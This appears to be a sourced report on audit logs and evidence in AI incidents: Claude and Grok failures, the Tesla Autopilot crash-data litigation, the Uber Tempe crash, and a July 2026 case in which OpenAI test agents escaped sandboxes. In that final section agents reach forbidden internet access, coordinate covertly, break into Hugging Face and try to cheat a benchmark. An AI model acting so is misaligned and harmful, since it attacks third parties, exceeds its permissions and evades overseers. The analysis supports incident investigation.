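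The request contained a valid token and an instruction to delete a volume, neither of which shows whether a person or an agent sent it. If the company had denied using an agent, or an employee had blamed one for their own mistake, Railway would have needed other evidence, such as the internet address or the pace of the requests.

With separate identities, each agent has its own account, and an audit log can record which agent acted, in which session and for which person. RFC 8693, an existing internet standard for exchanging access tokens, already has separate fields for the person and the program acting for that person. The session number matters because if 30 employees shared a single account called "agent", the account name would distinguish the software's actions from people's, but not one employee's task from another's.

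Even a complete entry of this kind could show only that an agent deleted tickets on behalf of an employee named Dana, not that she asked for the deletion. The agent might have misread her request or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's email. To find out, an investigator would use the session number to locate the transcript, which again is possible only if somebody kept the text.

A separate identity can also prevent the damage. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* recommends giving the agent a database account that can read data but not change it. This also improves the evidence, because PostgreSQL's standard settings don't log a successful deletion but do log a refused one, with an error and the full text of the command. The standard log line doesn't include the account name, so the company would have to add it.

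## Claude and Grok: faults caused by changes around the model

A complete transcript can still omit a change that explains a bad answer, such as a fault in the servers that ran the model. In 2025 and 2026, two AI companies traced poor or offensive output to such changes, not to changes in the models' weights. Anthropic published postmortems on two periods of declining quality in Claude. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, issued short statements after its chatbot Grok posted offensive material on X, the social network where it replies to users who tag it.

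### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of quietly swapping its models. On 17 September Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the decline to three separate faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises.

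One fault was in the routing software, which assigns each request to a group of servers. Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different size of context window. The fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

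Another fault affected Claude only on Google's TPU chips, not on the Nvidia or Amazon Trainium chips that Anthropic also uses. A misconfiguration of the TPU servers caused errors as Claude generated tokens, so some replies contained odd characters or broken code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

The remaining fault was in the TPU compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. Before choosing a token, a server can discard all but the most probable candidates, a step called top-k. A hidden compiler bug made a fast, approximate version of this step go wrong, which affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

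Suppose the heater assistant has written "Keep the air vent" and gives the next word a 92% chance of being "clear", 7% "open" and 1% "blocked". It would normally write "blocked" once in 100 replies. If a faulty top-k step discarded "clear", the assistant would write "blocked" once in eight replies. The source code would look correct because the mistake arises when the compiler translates it, so an investigator would need to know which compiler version the server used.

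Anthropic revised its account as it learned more. On 9 September the status page described two faults, and the second seems to combine the TPU corruption with the compiler error. On 12 September Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. An investigator should save each version of such a notice, because the dates and models in the first version may be wrong.

Sonnet 4's full name ended in the date 20250514 throughout. If the heater company had been using it on 31 August, an invocation log would have shown the correct model but no sign that about one request in six was going to the wrong servers.

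### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults promptly and that the company identified them only after many user reports. Anthropic's postmortem gave several reasons for the delay.

Its evaluations, the standard tests it runs on its models, were not sensitive enough. An average can hide a fault that affects a small share of requests. If 2% of requests reach a bad server and the success rate there falls from 70% to 50%, the overall rate falls by 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 500 tasks, chance alone typically moves the result by about two points.

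The symptoms also overlapped. Depending on the model and the chip, one user might see stray characters, another might get slightly weaker code, and a third might notice nothing. Engineers could not find a single cause that fitted all the reports.

Anthropic also had no clear way to link complaints to its recent changes. The routing fault got worse on 29 August, so a list of the company's changes that day would have been a good place to start. Leest and colleagues found the same problem in much smaller teams.

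### The limits on reading users' conversations

The postmortem also named Anthropic's privacy controls as an obstacle, because they limit engineers' access to users' conversations. People give Claude medical details, unpublished code and business plans. Without these controls, any engineer investigating a vague complaint could search thousands of strangers' chats, and a dishonest one could look up a particular person.

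The controls made it harder for engineers to reproduce the faults, because they needed the input that had produced a bad answer, and a complaint that "Claude is worse today" doesn't include it. Users could still send in their own examples, and Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. Rootly, which sells software for managing technical incidents, describes a company in this position as "flying blind", which overstates Anthropic's problem.

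It is unclear how much of the delay the controls caused. Engineers with unlimited access would still have had weak tests and overlapping symptoms. They could have seen from a garbled reply that something was wrong, but not which server or compiler had produced it.

Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive, run them in more places, and build better tools for investigating user reports without sacrificing privacy. None of these steps requires giving engineers free access to conversations. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, criticised the plan for relying on more evaluations when ordinary automated tests of the code seemed to be missing.

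*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated user complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in autumn 2025. A new feedback command let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. Users chose which conversations to report, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. One bug made replies switch language mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

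The Codex team also looked for links between how many users kept using Codex each hour and details such as the software version, server cluster and type of chip. Records for this kind of analysis need not contain any conversation text. The measure is crude because users leave for many reasons, but separate tests also showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI stopped using. The team found no single large fault that explained all the complaints.

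The same kind of record would help with a routing fault. Suppose one group of servers handles 16% of requests but accounts for 60 of 100 complaints. An engineer can work out from these counts alone that a request sent there is about eight times as likely to lead to a complaint as one sent elsewhere.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the problems to a series of changes to the program that connects the model to the user's files. This time the weights and the API had not changed.

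On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and later made the setting more prominent, but most users left it at medium, even though some had noticed worse results. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

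On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so its reasons for each edit remain available. The new code was supposed to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the code clear it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

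This bug could also mislead an investigator. Claude Code instructed the API to discard the old reasoning, so a transcript on the user's computer could still contain text that the model no longer received. Anyone who resampled from that transcript would give the model more information than it had during the failure.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After more complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. They found that the new line caused a 3% drop on one test and removed it on 20 April.

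A drop of that size is hard to detect. If it means a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 67%, a company would need to run about 3,800 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

The table shows what a user of Opus 4.6 would have had on different dates, assuming the latest version of Claude Code and the default effort setting.

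| Date in 2026 | Reasoning effort | Lost reasoning after an idle hour | 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | High | No | No |
| 10 March | Medium | No | No |
| 1 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 8 April | High | Yes | No |
| 12 April | High | No | No |
| 18 April | High | No | Yes |

The model had the same name on all six dates. A developer who tested Claude Code on 12 April would have found none of these faults, although users had good reason to complain the week before and the week after.

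Even Anthropic struggled to reproduce the lost reasoning, and its engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. An unrelated internal experiment interfered, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, including those in which engineers tested the public version.

Anthropic's public explanation also changed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied that users were largely to blame, and then that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Anthropic denies that it lacked transparency and says its postmortem fully documents the causes.

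Claude Code's saved transcripts gave users some evidence of their own. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code before studying it. This fits the causes Anthropic later gave, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim in her analysis. A user who kept the default 30-day deletion and waited for the postmortem would have lost the sessions from the first three weeks of March.

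Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and has built tools that make these changes easier to review and audit. It will also release riskier changes gradually. Gradual release limits the damage from a mistake, but two users may then have different systems on the same day, so the date alone isn't enough to tell which one a user had.

One commenter asked that Anthropic tell users whenever the prompt changes. InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed the line. Both accounts could be true, because the prompt may have contained other instructions about length.

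### The unauthorised prompt change at xAI

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about other subjects. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 AM PST. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values.

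The statement gives no end time, so it doesn't show how long the change was active. The start time is also slightly ambiguous, because California was on daylight time in May and "3:15 AM PST" could mean either 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. An investigator would need to know which time is correct to compare the change with the first strange replies.

xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but somebody got round it. The company did not disclose who, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). In organisational terms, at least one person could change what Grok told the public without a second person's approval. The review was therefore a rule that staff were supposed to follow, and xAI's systems did not reliably enforce it.

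xAI had already blamed an incident in February on an employee who changed the prompt without asking anyone. After the May incident, it promised checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could see and comment on every change.

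### The code change in July

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that ran before requests reached Grok. The update added old instructions the company had meant to retire. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the change was active for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

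That puts the end at about 3 PM on 8 July. xAI said it had noticed the problem that morning. If it meant morning in California, the bot kept running for at least three more hours.

xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt and testing whether the behaviour stops. It blamed lines that told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to repeat the extremist views of other users. This can't be the whole explanation, because Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted.

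The promised review of prompt changes might not have caught this one, because a reviewer comparing two versions of a prompt file would see no difference if code elsewhere added the harmful lines later. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), a group of US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had put in place since May and whether it had followed a different process for the July update.

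xAI had also added a line to Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The worst posts came within a day of the code change, which supports xAI's account, but the published line was only a few days old and may have contributed. xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the posts but kept a similar permission in Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

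xAI could have separated the two causes by running Grok on the same few thousand posts with neither change, with each one alone and with both. If only the versions with the old code produced antisemitic replies, its account would be convincing. The statement describes such experiments in general terms but gives no results, and outsiders did not have the old code to run their own.

### What outsiders could check

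People outside xAI could read Grok's posts, see when they appeared and compare successive versions of the published prompt, but they couldn't check who had made the May change, how that person had avoided review, or exactly which instructions Grok was following on 8 July.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for the July posts did not appear anywhere in the published prompt history. The line may be missing because it came from code outside the prompt, as xAI explained, or because the archive was incomplete. xAI updated the archive by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

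Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable alternative, because a model's answer about its instructions has the same weakness as the Replit agent's confession. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, to reveal its instructions, it refused and replied that its instructions prohibited this. Willison later thought that a display error might have caused this response, and that a prompt another user obtained might have come from a web search.

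Most large developers publish less than xAI. Of the eight companies in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading products. Anthropic's archive covers the Claude website and mobile apps but not its API, and it has omitted the tool descriptions that Claude receives. Willison (2026) used Claude Code to turn the archive into a Git history, which makes it easy to compare versions but doesn't make the record more certain, because the dates and text still came from Anthropic.

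Outsiders can also test a model regularly to detect changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints from ten providers and asked for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because of batching, these probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive sets of 24 requests and looked for unusually large changes.

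Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in more than four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about 14 cents a year. But the method can't distinguish new weights from a new prompt or different hardware. The researchers asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

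The method would not have settled either case. It works only with APIs that return probabilities, and the ten providers did not include Anthropic. It detected one suspected change in Grok 4, but through xAI's API, which may not use the same prompt as the bot on X.

### What a version record would need

A provider would have to record more than the model's name to identify faults like these. The table lists the information that would have distinguished each faulty system from a normal one.

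| Fault | Field | What the record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, misrouted requests | Routing | Server group and its context-window size |
| Claude, corrupted text | Hardware, settings | TPU, and the version of the server's configuration |
| Claude, compiler error | Hardware, software build | TPU, and the compiler version |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Settings | Effort set to medium |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Settings, software build | Instruction to discard reasoning; program version |
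| Claude Code, 25-word limit | Prompt | Hash of the full system prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt | New hash, with no matching approval |
| Grok, July 2025 | Prompt, software build | New hash, and the commit that added the old lines |

The record should also include a hash of the weights. The hash would not have changed in any of these cases, so investigators could have ruled out a new model immediately. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other changes that can alter a model's output, including fine-tuning and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory), both of which the hash would reveal.

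The provider has to hash the prompt after its software has fully assembled it, because a hash of the prompt file alone would have missed the lines that xAI's code added in July. When the Codex team compared the exact tokens its software had sent to the model over several months, it found a difference as small as two extra newline characters, which it concluded were harmless. The provider also needs to keep a copy of each prompt with its hash.

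Every request needs its own record, since two requests in the same minute can reach different servers. At 500 bytes each, records for a million requests a day would total about 180 GB a year and cost about $4 a month to store at Amazon's list price. They would contain no conversation text, so engineers could search them without reading anyone's chats.

Providers that don't want to reveal details of their hardware to customers or competitors could keep those details private and return a short code with each reply. The code would change whenever any of these fields changed. OpenAI has offered a limited version of this, called a system fingerprint, in its Chat Completions interface. If the heater company had saved such a code on 1 March, it could have asked its provider on 15 April whether that configuration had a known fault.

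## Missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Anthropic and xAI held the records of their own failures and decided how much to publish. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, but only if the company finds them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash in 2019, the car sent Tesla a detailed recording within moments of the impact, but Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have one.

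On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

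### What the car recorded and where the copies went

After a crash, the car's computer gathers its Autopilot data into a package that Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented video", which shows what the software detected and what commands it gave. The car normally compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla, whose system unpacks it and distributes the files across its servers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

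Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the upload worked and Tesla's servers sent the car an automatic confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, as is standard for Teslas. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the data usually stay on the chip until something overwrites them. By default, the only copy anyone could open normally was on Tesla's servers.

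The Florida Highway Patrol kept the car's computers. About two months after the crash, its investigator, Corporal David Riso, took two of them to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. The computers were the media unit, which runs the central screen, and the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. A technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

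The technician later attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said powering on the unit starts automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

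### Why Tesla's search found nothing

The plaintiffs (Angulo and Benavides Leon's family) asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video in May 2023. Tesla said it searched for the car by two identifiers, one for the Autopilot computer and one for the trip. By its account, it found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs but no snapshot, so it concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024, Tesla told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

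The failed search was weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seemed, because a file can be missing from an index if it never arrived, if the system indexed it wrongly or if someone removed the entry. The car's record of the upload could have distinguished these explanations, but Tesla said it had no access to the car's computers because it understood that the police had them. If Tesla kept a log of the confirmations its servers sent, that log would also have revealed the mistake.

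The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed powering on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly objected because he thought this could destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms that let him work from a forensic copy, which reproduces a chip's stored contents without running its software.

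After a joint inspection on 30 October, Tesla recovered more log data but still no snapshot. Greentheonly found the deleted data within minutes of opening the copy on his laptop. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers from the start.

### Negligence or concealment

The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had persuaded the police investigator not to request the snapshot, that someone at the company had tried to delete the server copy, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the data that remained in the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to declare Tesla liable without a trial, or at least to treat the alleged defect in Autopilot as proved.

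Tesla said it had searched diligently and made an honest mistake, or at worst a negligent one. It called the consultant's recovery methods unconventional and said it had no reason to try them. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, admitted the company had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

In April 2025 Bloom denied both of the plaintiffs' requests. She found that Tesla had been negligent, but the evidence did not persuade her that the company had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs also had the data in time for the July trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs for the recovery and the related legal work.

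It is unclear what happened to the server copy. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argues that the plaintiffs' experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. Both statements could be true if they refer to different copies, since the experts recovered theirs from the car. An audit log of Tesla's servers could show whether anyone deleted the file, and who.

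### What the data showed about the car and the driver

The recovered data let both sides argue about specific times and distances. The table combines the distances that Thadani and Siddiqui give for the augmented video, a radar distance that the plaintiffs claimed in their request for sanctions, and a time from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The conversions between distance and time assume a constant 62 mph.

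| Event | Distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the parked Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 ft | Over 3.8 s |
| The video shows the car detecting a vehicle | About 170 ft | 1.9 s |
| Autopilot switches itself off and shows a visual alert | About 150 ft | 1.65 s |
| The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian | About 116 ft | 1.3 s |

Hard braking from 62 mph on a dry road takes roughly 160 feet. If the software could not reasonably have reacted before the detection at 170 feet, it had almost no room to spare. If it should have reacted to the radar, it had room to warn McGee and to brake. But radar also picks up roadside signs and other harmless objects, and braking for all of them would be dangerous.

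The plaintiffs emphasised that the car gave McGee no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes, although it had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, as Fortune reported in July 2025.

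Tesla's records also showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. After a strikeout, he often parked briefly and then turned Autopilot back on. This was evidence that McGee was a careless driver, but also that Tesla had recorded his misuse of Autopilot and done little to restrict it.

Smith told the jury that the video helped Tesla because it proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake.

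The data did not settle why the car failed to brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking, and the records did not show why the car had switched Autopilot off. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could brake automatically for an object outside its lane. But the video showed the software planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe, which makes it harder to treat the Tahoe as irrelevant to the route.

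No recording from the car could show what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought he had relied on the car to make up for his inattention, but she conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone if the system had been unavailable.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury assigned the company 33% of the responsibility.

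By Tesla's account, Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the missing data could not justify punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue at trial that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about defects in the car. Tesla asked for a new trial, saying this had turned the jury against it. It cited Cummings's statement to the press that the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Cummings was a witness, not a juror, so the statement is weak evidence of the jury's reasons.

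Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which leads a coalition that also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

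### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigators had much better access to the evidence after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, obtained Uber's system logs and worked with the company's engineers to interpret them. The NTSB's 2019 report shows how the software classified Herzberg over time.

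| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
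| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. When it finally detected the danger, a feature Uber had added to prevent false alarms delayed braking for one second.

Investigators could see the changing labels in the logs, but they needed to know how the software was designed to understand why the changes mattered. Uber supplied that information and later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. According to Uber, the new version would have identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact. A replay like this requires the original sensor data as well as a list of what the software detected.

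The main difference between the Uber and Tesla cases was access to the data. The NTSB could examine Uber's records during its investigation, whereas the Florida plaintiffs spent about 17 months trying to get Tesla's. Uber's records were detailed because the car was a test vehicle, and engineers need data from test drives to improve the software. The Tesla snapshot also contained enough information to show detections and planned paths frame by frame.

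### What US rules require a car to store

Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of basic measurements around a crash. US rules do not require manufacturers to install one, but if a car has one, a federal regulation, Part 563, requires it to store data such as speed, accelerator position, braking, seat-belt use and airbag timing. The regulation does not require it to store what the car's software detected, what path it planned or whether a system like Autopilot was on.

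For cars of the Model S's age, the rule required five seconds of data from before the crash, at two readings per second. Those readings could have shown McGee's speed and his foot on the accelerator, but not that the car had detected the Tahoe. An investigator with only this record would know far more about the driver's mistakes than about the software's.

In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, extended the period to 20 seconds with ten readings per second. The rule as published gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply and did not add perception or planning data to the list. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, though it narrowed this requirement in June 2025. These reports are not recordings of what the software did.

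California law goes further for autonomous vehicles, requiring them to save sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format. The manufacturer must keep the data for three years. The requirement does not cover driver-assistance systems like McGee's, which a human must supervise.

### When the manufacturer controls the only readable copy

Under federal rules, EDR data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and the manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading them is commercially available. No comparable rules applied to the Autopilot snapshot. Riso had the physical evidence but depended on the company under investigation to read it.

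Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Such controls can protect drivers, because crash data may include video and location records that a thief could otherwise read from a scrapped car. They also make owners and police more dependent on Tesla's cooperation. A court can order a company to search its servers, but it cannot easily tell whether an unsuccessful search was thorough.

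As a simple safeguard, the car could give its owner a receipt after each crash upload, with the time, the file's identifier and its hash. The receipt would not reveal the file's contents, so it would pose little risk to privacy. In this case it would have shown in 2023 that the snapshot had reached Tesla, and the plaintiffs could have used the hash to check that any file Tesla produced was the original. They would still have needed Tesla to find the file, unless the car also kept its own copy until the owner or the police agreed to delete it.

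## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In the Tesla case, one company held the only readable copy of the evidence. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies and several outside services held pieces of it. Neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible until a week after the attack.

OpenAI was running internal tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, the store from which they were allowed to download software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, mainly to find information that would help them cheat on the test.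 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, all supposed to work alone, exchanged messages through Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

### One credential for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential by design, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. An investigator therefore could not tell from the account name in a log entry which agent had acted, and needed another record, such as the sandbox's address or a transcript containing the same command.

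OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but this did not give each agent its own identity. METR quotes an agent that noticed on 8 July that it could browse the store without logging in. The agents signed their messages with names they had made up, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then began using cryptographic signatures. These could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which of OpenAI's runs had produced them. METR identified the runs by matching messages to transcripts.

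Hugging Face's access logs could also record the agents' activity under the name of a user who had nothing to do with the attack, because the agents had found users' credentials exposed on the internet.

### Three early warnings

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

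Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it in June. The record already existed, so better logging would not have fixed this. OpenAI needed a way to get the June finding to the people handling the July alert.

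The preserved storage matters because OpenAI switched to a rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July and told METR that the switch had erased every message on the earlier board. Yet OpenAI's timeline describes messages and files from April, May and June, so OpenAI evidently still had some record of them, perhaps in the preserved storage. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, and the agent in it had already found other agents leaving messages.

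### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

The agents started on 9 July by taking over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the internet. They used it as a base and entered Hugging Face's systems only on 11 July, so Hugging Face's own logs could not cover the first two days of the incident.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. According to the company's summary, which the security expert Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it then matched these logs with records from its own platform and recovered about 17,600 actions. It grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

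A sandbox log can show which command an agent sent, and a platform log can show what arrived and what the platform returned. With only its own logs, Hugging Face would have had to work out which of the many requests it received belonged together. It could recover 17,600 actions using both sets of logs, but the true total may be higher. The agents had full control of the sandbox and could have deleted its logs.

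Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told the magazine that every destructive request the agents made to the company's cloud services included a setting that only simulates the result. A log that kept the name of each request but not its settings would have made these requests look like real attempts to destroy something.

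Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. An investigator who confused the two periods could request logs for the wrong dates.

### Why it used its own model for the analysis

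Hugging Face used AI agents to read the logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of days.

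Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. It does not argue that providers should drop their filters, which also stop real attackers. OpenAI's filters similarly interfered with METR's analysis until OpenAI gave METR access without them. An investigator without such access would need a model of their own.

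### Matching the two investigations

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

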